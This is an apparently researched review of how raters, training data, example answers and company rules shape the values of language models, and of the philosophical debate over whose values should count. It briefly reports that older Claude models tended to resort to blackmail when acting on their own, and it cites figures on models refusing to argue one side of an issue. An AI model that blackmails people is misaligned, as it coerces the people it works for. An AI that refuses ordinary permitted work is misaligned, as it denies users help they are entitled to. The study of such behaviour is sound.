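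A reward model's scores therefore reflect both raters' choices and tendencies already present in the language model. Those tendencies probably matter most where the labels give little guidance. For example, raters who compare recipes and computer code never indicate whether they rank freedom above love, but the reward model still scores both words. The test used mostly one-word answers, which may exaggerate the difference. A simple explanation based on national culture doesn't fit the difference either, because Google and Meta are both American companies.

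### What models learn from example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how supervised fine-tuning changes the positions a model takes. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on two popular sets of example answers, stopping at intervals to ask 550 questions adapted from PRISM on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic.

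One set of examples, WildChat, comes from real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. After training on it, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. In the other set, Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its probability of supporting immigration by 15 points and barely changed its probability of giving a neutral answer. Both datasets were made to teach a model to follow instructions, not to shape its views on immigration.

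Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, found another effect that appears at this stage. They put 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life in a place of the model's choice, to eight models in each of 24 languages. The models usually chose a country where people speak the language of the question. When they chose another country, five of the eight named Japan most often, and two named the United States.

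To see where this came from, the researchers compared versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish a version from every training stage. They measured how evenly its answers in English were spread over countries, where 1 is perfectly even. The largest OLMo model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.65 after it learned from example answers, as its choices concentrated on Japan and the United States. By the end of training, the score had recovered only to 0.71. The comparison isn't perfect, because the pretrained versions had to complete a sentence while the later ones answered a question.

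A model can choose Japan as an example without endorsing Japanese values, but the finding is still some evidence against the view that models simply absorb the outlook of American raters. The result may also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose between answers from 12 countries, and by default they mostly picked British and American ones. In *Location Not Found* (2026), instruction tuning made models default to the United States more often, but also reduced their tendency to over- or under-represent other regions.

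Raters can also influence a model through the example answers they write, such as those OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT. When developers train a new model on an older model's answers, as with WildChat, the new model may inherit the outlook of the older model's raters, even if its own developers never hired raters.

### How far preference labels move a model

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their models on preference data, including the labels from Anthropic's early crowdworkers. They concluded that this stage caused little or no change in the models' positions. Their runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback, weaken that conclusion a little. One training method made a model 27 percentage points more likely to give a supportive answer about climate change and 18 points more likely to give one about immigration, though another method, DPO, raised support on both topics by no more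 than two points.

The researchers think that labels usually change little because the two responses in a pair tend to take the same position and differ mainly in style, which fits the finding that ordinary candidate sets contain little variety. To test this explanation, they wrote new pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the labels always favoured the supportive response, DPO made a model 53 points more likely to support immigration. Labels that favoured the opposing response moved the model only part of the way towards opposing it.

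RLHF with a reward model barely moved the same model in either direction, because a penalty kept it close to where it had started. A weaker penalty allowed more movement. So the same labels can change a model's values a great deal or hardly at all, depending on settings unrelated to the raters.

A reward model can also strongly favor some answers without changing the language model's answers. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model that helped train Starling, one of their four chat models, to score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of the 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans correlated at 0.93 with the poll's. But Starling ranked countries much as Mistral had before any of this training. The researchers think preference training included so few questions about countries that the reward model couldn't affect Starling's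 answers to them.

All of this evidence comes from open models, most of them small. Bhatia and colleagues point to a 2026 study of Google's Gemini that found that example answers also account for its safety properties, so the pattern may extend to larger models. But companies now run reinforcement learning for much longer than these experiments did, and their labels could have more influence than those in a public dataset.

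### Company and state rules

Rules are the hardest influence to isolate because companies apply them at several stages. Refusals give the clearest hint of their effect. In the European audit, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the time and Mistral's large model less than 1%, on the same questions. The 11 models in *Clash of Languages* refused to argue against a position nearly three times as often as for one, and three models accounted for most of these refusals. Company policy is a more likely explanation than raters or web text, which would probably have spread the refusals more evenly across models.

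We learn less from comparisons between Western and Chinese models. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models prioritize values such as autonomy, and Chinese models values such as harmony. This difference could arise because each group learned from local raters, but also because the groups were trained on different texts, imitated different examples or followed different laws on what a chatbot may say. A study would have to vary these factors one at a time to separate their effects.

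### When the answers depend on the format

Audits assume that a model has fairly stable positions to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models of the time with 180 questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. Neither change affects the question's meaning, but the average answer often moved by more than the typical difference between countries in those surveys, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

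Prompting models to answer as people from a particular country didn't help much. Even with the best prompts the researchers found, the models' answers were almost twice as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other.

An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they offered four answers, each favouring one side or the other. When they added a fifth answer, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time, so the ranking was at least partly a product of the answers on offer.

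There are good replies to this objection, at least for some audits. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the answers in a different order, and their results held. Averaging over many wordings also helps. In *Clash of Languages*, systematic differences made up 12% of the variance between single passages. With ten differently worded requests, the variance due to wording falls to a tenth, and the systematic share of the variance in the average rises to

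12 / (12 + 88/10) = 58%

Averaging over all 11 models as well made the results even more reliable. When the researchers split each set of passages in half, the patterns across languages and topics in the two halves correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.40 for a single model on a single topic in a single language.

So an audit can be right about a broad pattern even when any single answer is nearly worthless. But averaging removes only the effects that vary with the wording. If every question leaves out "no preference", asking a thousand of them will only measure the same distortion more precisely. The 20 repetitions in the European audit don't remove wording effects either, because the wording was the same each time.

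Before-and-after comparisons have a limited advantage here. Researchers can ask both versions of a model the same question, but the same words can amount to different tests, because a pretrained model may treat a survey question as text to continue while a chat model treats it as a request. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who conduct audits publish their plans in advance and try to overturn their own results.

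### Working back from a model to its raters

The opinions expressed by the feedback-trained OpenAI models in the 2023 audit leaned towards those of educated Americans and represented people over 65 poorly. Most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were young graduates. This match suggests that the models learned their raters' opinions, but doesn't prove it.

The explanation for age doesn't work, because models with no feedback training also represented older people poorly. The explanation for education might be right, but OpenAI's researchers, who chose the raters and wrote the instructions, also had degrees. The audit couldn't have detected the influence of the raters' nationality, because it compared the models only with Americans, and many of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

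The reverse inference is just as unsafe. Suppose a company hires raters from only one city, and an audit finds that its model answers survey questions much as people across the world do. The raters may have shared those people's opinions, or their labels may not have covered the survey's subjects. In the second case, the model could still go wrong on tasks the labels did affect, such as wording a message of condolence.

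An audit can test whether a model's answers suit the people who use it. If a model consistently gives answers that most Nigerians would reject, a company can't defend it by pointing to a diverse rater pool. But the company can't learn from the audit whether to hire more Nigerian raters, write different example answers or start from another base model. Measuring how much the raters matter requires training the same model twice and changing only who supplies the labels.

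## Experiments that change whose feedback is used

Training the same model on the judgments of people in several countries is expensive because it takes thousands of preference labels per country. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this cost by starting from existing survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead asked members of the public how their models should behave, and used the answers to write or revise rules.

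### Turning survey answers into preference labels

The Integrated Values Survey combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. Its 2017–2022 round covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, such as whether children should learn obedience or independence. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services. They then selected 100 people from each of 20 countries so that each sample matched its country's mix of sex, age and education.

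For each person and each group of questions, a language model used the person's answers and demographic details to write five requests for advice. It gave each request two responses, one the person would presumably prefer and one they would presumably reject. In one example, a Zimbabwean with elderly parents asks whether it is acceptable to stay and look after them instead of going to war for the country. A further step expanded the short responses into chatbot-style answers. The researchers report roughly 500,000 comparisons in total, although five requests for each of 2,000 people and 41 groups of questions make 410,000.

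Each label is a language model's prediction of which answer a person would choose, based on what they told an interviewer, so no Zimbabwean compared the two answers about military service. The predictions seem to follow the survey closely, since 49 of the 50 comparisons the researchers checked by hand matched the person's survey answers. The scenarios were less reliable, and one featured a cannabis shop in Japan, where marijuana is illegal.

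The researchers also tested whether the conversion preserved differences between countries. They trained a simple program to guess the country of each of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the synthetic comparisons, compared with 20% by chance. This is compatible with the finding that country predicts little about any single answer, because the program used all of each person's answers together. Differences among people within each country also stayed about as large as in the survey.

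The 78.0% may be slightly too high, because the language models knew where each person lived and could have put local details into the preferred responses. The researchers tried to remove such clues by subtracting a numerical summary of the rejected responses from that of the preferred ones, but this works only if both kinds of response contain the clues equally.

### Training a model for each country

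For each of the five countries, Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 18,000 comparisons. They tested the models against GLOBE, which is independent of the survey and studied more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as how much it rewards performance and accepts hierarchy.

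Each model answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or pay more to the best performers. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on the same scale of 1 to 7. The error for a country is

error = average over the nine dimensions of |model's mean score − country's score|

For India, training cut the error by 27.7%, from 1.304 points to 0.943. The smallest reduction was 15.7%, for Japan. Telling the original model where the user came from cut the error by 6.3% at most. Training on Community Alignment, which contains choices by real people, helped moderately for India but not for Brazil, even though it supplied more comparisons. The method worked less well on two Qwen models, reducing the error for Brazil by 6% to 7%.

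These results are weaker evidence than they appear that each country's own answers matter. The five trained models differed from one another by only 0.089 points on average, while the countries differed by 0.494, so the models retained only about 18% of the variation between countries.

If the Indian and Brazilian models are a typical distance apart, the Brazilian model's error for India is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, far below the original model's 1.304. Training on Brazilians' answers would therefore have produced at least three quarters of the improvement for India that training on Indians' answers did. Much of the training may have moved the model towards something all five countries share. Scoring each model against the other four countries would show whether it did.

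The models were so alike partly because they were trained with DPO. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses instead, the models kept up to 30% of the variation between countries.

A comparison within India gives better evidence that the source of the labels matters. Using the same language models and procedure, the researchers generated 5,000 comparisons from real Indians' survey answers and 5,000 from fictional descriptions of people with some connection to India. Training on the survey-based comparisons cut the error by 18.1%, while training on the fictional ones cut it by 7.0%. The survey answers evidently contained information about Indian values that the fictional descriptions lacked.

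### What the evaluators recognized

The researchers also asked 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare responses from the trained and original models without knowing which was which. In one dilemma, a senior job opens up, but applying would mean competing with colleagues. One response is to apply, and the other is to hold back for the sake of good relationships at work.

Evaluators chose the trained model's response with a probability of 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. The result in Brazil was not significantly different from an even split. Another 72 people in India and Brazil compared the trained model with one trained on Community Alignment. They preferred the first model with a probability of 0.57, which was also not significantly different from an even split.

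The test used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the results for ordinary requests would probably be closer to even. Some evaluators may have responded to local detail more than to values. When a user wanted help planning a family reunion, the trained model suggested a WhatsApp group, and one evaluator called this "quintessentially Indian".

The evaluators judged which response was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not which one they preferred. Agarwal and colleagues also asked about people's own values, but left those answers out of the analysis because the sample was too small to represent a population. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. That person's answer could have counted as a success for the trained model even if they preferred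 the original model's response.

So the test shows that people in India and Japan could recognize something of their country in the trained models. It doesn't show that they would prefer to use those models, and a response could have done well by matching a national stereotype.

### A constitution from a public vote

A company that trains its model on written principles can change whose judgment counts by changing who writes those principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey firm's tools didn't let them balance the sample by race, and they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

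Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on the 275 statements left after the researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand. A program then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

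group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.74 and is included. If 99% of group A and 60% of group B support it, overall support is still 86%, but the score is 0.59, which is below the threshold.

Each opinion group therefore has something close to a veto. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, and the objection holds for minorities too small to form an opinion group. Suppose 5% of the population belong to a religion that rejects a statement, and all of them are in group A, where they make up 7.5% of the members. If 95% of everyone else agrees with the statement, it scores about 0.83 and passes easily.

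The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's constitution at the time. It put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible to disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness. Only the constitution could explain a consistent difference between the models, so this is a much cleaner comparison than an audit of two companies' models. The models did equally well at mathematics and language tasks, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On questions designed to elicit stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large drop for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked,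 the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The researchers also compared the two models' political opinions, using the survey questions from the 2023 audit by Santurkar and colleagues. They found that neither model leaned further than the other towards liberals or conservatives, but the public's model matched every political group less closely, by two to three percentage points. They think this happened because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may want a chatbot that doesn't answer survey questions as they would, so a low score in an audit doesn't prove that a model fails to behave as they want.

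*C3AI* (2025) points out that neither this project nor earlier work measured how well a model follows each principle in its constitution. Participants also voted on statements one at a time, so their votes did not determine what the model should do when two principles conflict.

### Changes to OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar project with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Participants ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. Three of the responses were meant to reflect different opinions of the ideal answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

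OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This average can hide differences between countries. If Americans made up a third of the pool and agreed with the ranking 90% of the time, while everyone else agreed 75% of the time, the average would still be 80%. The model that did the ranking had also learned from earlier human preference data, so it may have interpreted vague rules the way earlier raters would have liked.

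To turn disagreements into new rules, OpenAI had a model propose changes to the Model Spec and keep those that brought its ranking closer to the participants'. A researcher also wrote proposals after reading people's choices and explanations. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. They considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as the possibility that a more permissive rule could make mass political manipulation easier.

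LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported that OpenAI updated its guidance on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow politically tailored content or erotica, despite support from participants. It may have had good reasons, but these decisions show that participants could only advise the company. OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final wording matched what they meant. The project changed rules, and its results don't compare models trained before and after the change.

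### Asking people for their reasons

OpenAI also asked the same participants for their reasons. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

In a follow-up study, 982 people, including 297 newcomers, ranked new responses to some of the prompts. Individuals preferred the response that met more of the crowd's criteria, with each criterion weighted by its rating, a little over 60% of the time. The criteria put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the participants' combined ranking. They therefore captured part of what people cared about, but predicted the group's preferences much better than an individual's.

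One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the response to leave out religious commentary, while another criterion was to include Islamic context to explain why people accept the practice. Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version of the dataset with at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For this prompt, they kept the criteria on neutral tone, cited evidence, effects on gender equality and simple analogies, but not the one on Islamic context.

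The researchers acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. The full version keeps the disagreement, but using it to score a response still requires a rule for combining criteria. The researchers' rule multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it, so it gets half the weight of a criterion with the same average rating from 16 people (16^¼ = 2). Hitzig and colleagues mainly recommend the scores for diagnosing disagreements, and warn that a model trained to maximize them could learn to satisfy a checklist. Collective alignment remains part of OpenAI's plans, according to the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

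In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) examined people's reasons more closely. They objected that the statements in Anthropic's public vote were often too vague to guide a model. For example, people agree with "The AI should always do the right thing" because everyone can interpret it differently.

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that a person uses to make a choice and cares about for its own sake. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, being a good place for an intimate conversation may be a value in this sense, while being open is only a practical requirement.

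The researchers gave a representative sample of 500 Americans three deliberately divisive prompts. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. A chatbot interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in such a situation and summarized each value on a card. "Honesty" could produce several cards, such as one about admitting the limits of the evidence and another about speaking from the heart when it feels risky.

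Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser for that situation. A value counts as wiser if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because it captures what mattered in the other or balances it with something else. The researchers combined these judgments into a network called a moral graph, which a model could use to pick the wisest values for a given request. They didn't average people's values because they thought an average would discard what people had learned from experience. For example, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, though nobody had designated the women as experts.

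Among participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction with the process. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so nobody could judge whether the model's answers would satisfy the same people.

The method also sets some disagreements aside. If a participant says abortion is murder, the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what mattered in them. The result may be a card about helping someone learn from people with more life experience, which a supporter of abortion rights might also endorse. The two could still disagree about whether the girl may have an abortion, and a chatbot advising her can't always avoid that question. Asking which value is "wiser" also assumes people can recognize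 moral progress in the same direction. Where values are incommensurable, as Graeber thought some are, there may be no wiser value that includes both.

### National stereotypes and minorities within a country

Training a separate model for each country still imposes a single value standard within each country. In PLURAL, the 100 people from one country share one set of scores, even if they disagree sharply. A religious group that makes up 3% of the country would supply about three of them, and the researchers didn't balance the samples by religion or ethnicity. An Indian Christian using the Indian model could therefore get advice based mostly on the answers of people from other religions.

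The survey also includes views that many people in the same country would find harmful. For example, some respondents said that men should have more right to a job than women, and PLURAL contains responses that defend this view. Training nevertheless barely changed the models' average error on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the original model's safety training limited the change. They leave open whether matching some countries more closely would represent them well or spread a harmful bias. A woman looking for work in a country where this view is common might reasonably object to a chatbot that based its advice to her on the national average.

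Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the risk of stereotyping but didn't measure how often their trained models stereotype a user. There is more direct evidence that models stereotype users when they infer culture from language. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, asked three open models everyday questions in eight languages. A model might name Shakespeare when asked about literature in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish, even if it had been told that the user was British.

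When the prompt specified a nationality, agreement between each model's answers in different languages was only 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Resck and colleagues then used DPO to train each model to prefer whichever answer it gave in the most languages, which raised agreement to 0.41, 0.47 and 0.66. The method used no human labels, so preference training can weaken a stereotype without a more diverse rater pool. But consistency is a limited goal, because a model that gave a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language would be perfectly consistent.

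### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Resck and colleagues trained their models only on multiple-choice questions, but the models became more consistent in their free-form answers too. PLURAL's models also improved on dilemmas from a different source. In both studies, though, the new tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks. PLURAL's comparisons were all in English and took the form of advice, so the results provide little evidence of how a model trained for Brazil would word a message of condolence in Portuguese.

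Anthropic's experience with older Claude models gives mixed evidence on whether training in one kind of situation carries over to another. Kutasov and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF on chat conversations had not prepared the models for situations where they could act on their own. But training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas greatly reduced its own tendency to resort to blackmail, even though the two situations are very different.

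It is therefore hard to predict how far the values of a new group of raters would spread through a model's behaviour. A model trained on Indian survey answers might give more typically Indian career advice, yet handle a family's medical decision much as before. Evaluators who saw only the career advice could not tell that the model's handling of medical decisions had barely changed.

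## Arguments about whose values should count

Suppose a survey finds that 70% of adults in a country think a daughter should marry the man her parents choose. Suppose also that everyone understood the question, answered honestly and would give the same answer next month. A company would then know what people there value, but not what its chatbot should tell a daughter who asks whether to obey her parents. The survey can't show whether the 70% are right, or whether being in the majority entitles them to decide for her.

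### The anthropologists' statement of 1947

The United Nations faced a similar problem when it drafted a declaration of rights for all human beings. In the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), Melville Herskovits asked how such a declaration could apply to everyone rather than express only the values of Western Europe and America.

He argued from three principles. People develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. Scientists have found no technique for ranking cultures as better or worse. Standards and values are therefore relative to the culture they come from, and a declaration based on one culture's moral code will apply less well to the rest of humanity. He concluded that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom.

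Herskovits also pointed out that Europeans and Americans had treated their own idea of freedom as absolute while denying millions of colonized people control of their affairs, and that some of the men who wrote the American Declaration of Independence owned slaves.

Julian Steward, an anthropologist at Columbia University, replied that anthropologists surely did not mean to approve of the caste system in India, racial caste in the United States or the values of Nazi Germany. Herskovits had allowed for the last case by suggesting that a people's "underlying cultural values" could restrain a government that oppressed its citizens or conquered its neighbours. Steward called this "the fatal breach in the dyke" and asked which values these were. The association either tolerated everything or disapproved of some values while saying that science gave it no basis for doing so.

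The association later changed its position. In 1999 its members voted for a *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which starts from the UN's Universal Declaration and commits anthropologists to protest when a society denies its own members the chance to develop their capacity for culture. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* describes rights as inherent in human existence, but adds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of them on another.

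Englund (2016), in *Human rights*, defends Herskovits by reading him as a critic of power rather than a relativist. Herskovits complained that colonial rulers had overlooked the "hard core of similarities between cultures", and someone who thought cultures had no standards in common would be unlikely to make that complaint. This reading fits the passages on colonial history better than it fits the third principle, which calls values relative.

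### From difference to relativism

The third principle resembles what Rachels and Rachels (2019), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, call the cultural differences argument. Its premise is that different cultures have different moral codes, and its conclusion is that morality has no objective truth, only opinions that vary by culture. The classic example comes from Herodotus, who wrote that the Greeks burned their dead fathers, the Callatians ate theirs, and each people was horrified by the other's custom.

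Moral disagreement between societies doesn't prove relativism, because what people believe doesn't determine what is true. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat and others that it is round, but nobody concludes that the earth has no shape. Relativism could still be true, but Rachels and Rachels reject it on separate grounds. If it were true, they argue, nobody could condemn slavery in a society that approved of it, or call its abolition progress.

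A relativist can reply that the comparison with the earth helps her case. Anyone who doubts that the earth is round can check. Now imagine a mother and daughter who agree on every fact about a proposed marriage, including how happy each choice would probably make everyone, but still disagree about whether a daughter owes her parents obedience. No observation would settle their disagreement. Perhaps the best explanation is that there is nothing to discover beyond what each woman's upbringing taught her. This version of the argument offers relativism as the best explanation of disagreements that remain when people agree on all the facts, rather than trying to deduce it from disagreement alone.

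Rachels and Rachels think there are fewer such disagreements than it seems. People who refuse to eat a cow because it may be somebody's reincarnated grandmother agree with us that eating grandmothers is wrong, and disagree only about whether a cow could be one. Still, some disagreements about obedience would probably remain even if people agreed on the facts. Relativism also has a problem of its own. No observation settles whether it is true either, yet few relativists conclude that it is true only for people brought up to believe it.

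Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that no standard stands above all cultures. It doesn't follow that no culture may judge another, because "never judge another culture" would itself be a standard for everyone. A relativist might say that each code applies within its own territory, so that German soldiers became subject to Polish norms when they invaded Poland. But that rule also has to hold for everyone, and it doesn't make clear which code applies when a woman in Toronto asks a Californian company's chatbot about her parents in Jaipur.

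Rachels and Rachels point out that someone can judge a custom wrong without wanting to intervene to stop it. Judgment and intervention are harder for an AI company to separate, because its developers' judgments shape every answer its chatbot gives to millions of people. Someone who rejects relativism therefore still has reason to share Herskovits's worry about powerful outsiders.

### Giving the answer her society would give

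A 25-year-old woman in Jaipur tells a chatbot that her parents have chosen a husband for her, but she would rather marry a colleague. She asks whether she should obey them. None of the writers below discusses this case, so the replies attributed to them are inferences from their principles.

The argument for representing each culture is that the woman has to live with the advice among family and neighbours who have expectations of her, and a foreign company has no obvious right to substitute its own. If the preferences of people in her society are the best evidence of those expectations, the company should train the model on those preferences. The model would then give the reply that most people there prefer, which might be that she should obey. The company would need labels from a representative sample, but Indians in general, people in Jaipur and members of her religious community might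 prefer different replies. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating whether a country, a subgroup or the whole population defines success.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to models that represent local opinion because very large populations hold harmful values. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child's upbringing requires physical punishment, and they list support in India for separating castes in marriage as a value that hundreds of millions of people hold. If the parents objected to the colleague because of his caste, such a model might take their side.

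A defender could exclude harmful values, but would need a standard from outside the culture to identify them. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) suggest a better reply in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*. They argue that companies should ask which values people consider relevant to a particular AI system, instead of importing values from general surveys. Many people in Jaipur might think that daughters should obey their parents, but also that an AI system shouldn't tell them to. This approach would remove some of the harm, though not in places where people do want the system to say it.

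### Principles that everyone can accept

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, starts from the philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live. Even someone who had found the true morality couldn't convince everyone by evidence and reasoning, so building AI on it would impose one group's values on the rest. Gabriel concludes that developers should look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people with different values can all accept, each for their own reasons.

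If no consensus exists yet, Gabriel suggests asking what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone behind the veil could turn out to be the daughter, her mother or the colleague. Gabriel thinks people there would want AI to be safe, and suggests more tentatively that they would want to keep control of their own lives. They would probably want a chatbot to explain what obeying and refusing might each involve, and to leave the decision about marriage to the daughter. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows principles to vary somewhat with local customs, so the chatbot might say more about family duties in Jaipur than in Stockholm.

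For this, the company would need to ask people who disagree about marriage whether they could all accept the same rule for chatbots, rather than which reply they liked best. Anthropic's public vote was a simple version of this.

The parents may object to Gabriel's starting assumption that people are free and equal. They may believe that the family should decide whom a daughter marries. Gabriel can answer that they needn't give up this belief, because they only have to agree on rules for AI. They might well prefer a chatbot that leaves the question open to one that a foreign company has trained to side with daughters. But they could fairly reply that leaving the question open treats obedience as optional, which already favours the daughter.

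People may also agree on a principle and mean different things by it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness, but substantial disagreement about what those principles meant. People in Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in writing the documents. Gabriel thinks talk of a consensus might be premature.

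Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that even clear principles take judgment to apply. He points to findings that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles conflict or favour neither response. "Respect the user's autonomy" and "respect family ties" both bear on the daughter's question, so a rater has to decide which matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters' discretion to that of judges, and argues that raters have too much of it and that nobody examines how they use it.

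### A floor beneath every culture

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) that an adequate consensus on human rights already exists. They say that these rights protect interests nearly everyone shares, and that African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions all offer some support for them. They conclude that AI systems should respect human rights everywhere, and that this is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

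Article 16 of the Universal Declaration requires the free and full consent of both spouses. A model that followed it would tell the daughter that she is entitled to refuse, direct her to help if her parents threatened her, and decline to help them force her. But an arranged marriage that she willingly accepts violates no right, so the floor rules out coercion but doesn't determine whether she should say yes. A company would need feedback from lawyers and from people who have faced forced marriage to find out where persuasion becomes coercion, and a majority vote for obedience would not count on that question.

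Critics reply, much as Herskovits did, that powerful Western countries are presenting their own values as universal. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western states have used human rights selectively for political ends. They answer that people in poorer countries helped demand international protection and build the institutions behind it, and that anti-colonial movements used human rights to resist foreign interference. This is a good answer to the charge that human rights are Western values, but it doesn't settle how to interpret those rights, for example whether consent is free when a mother says that a refusal will make her ill.

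Kazeev and Phan propose a different floor. They say a model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. They answer the charge of cultural bias by arguing that each of these standards can be tested without relying on public opinion. For example, accuracy can be checked against the facts, and the competence of advice against its outcomes. Above the floor, they want models to adapt to cultural differences such as individualism and collectivism. They consider career advice incompetent if it wrongly assumes that the user is an individualist.

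They say their floor would keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but a chatbot could advise the daughter to marry within her caste for the sake of family peace without saying anything false, hiding anything or breaking a law. The advice might also be competent if peace with her parents were her main goal. To rule it out, the floor would need a principle against discrimination, which is the kind of moral commitment found in human rights.

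### What a good assistant would do

A company could instead try to add up the preferences of everyone involved. Supporters of this approach appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences fit a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome), that the AI's do too, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

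U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Suppose refusing the match is worth 10 to the daughter and −6 to each parent. With equal weights, the total is 10 − 12 = −2, and the model should advise her to obey. If her weight is twice that of each parent, the total is 20 − 12 = 8, and it should advise her to refuse. The theorem doesn't determine which weights are right. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial person should imagine having the same chance of being anyone.

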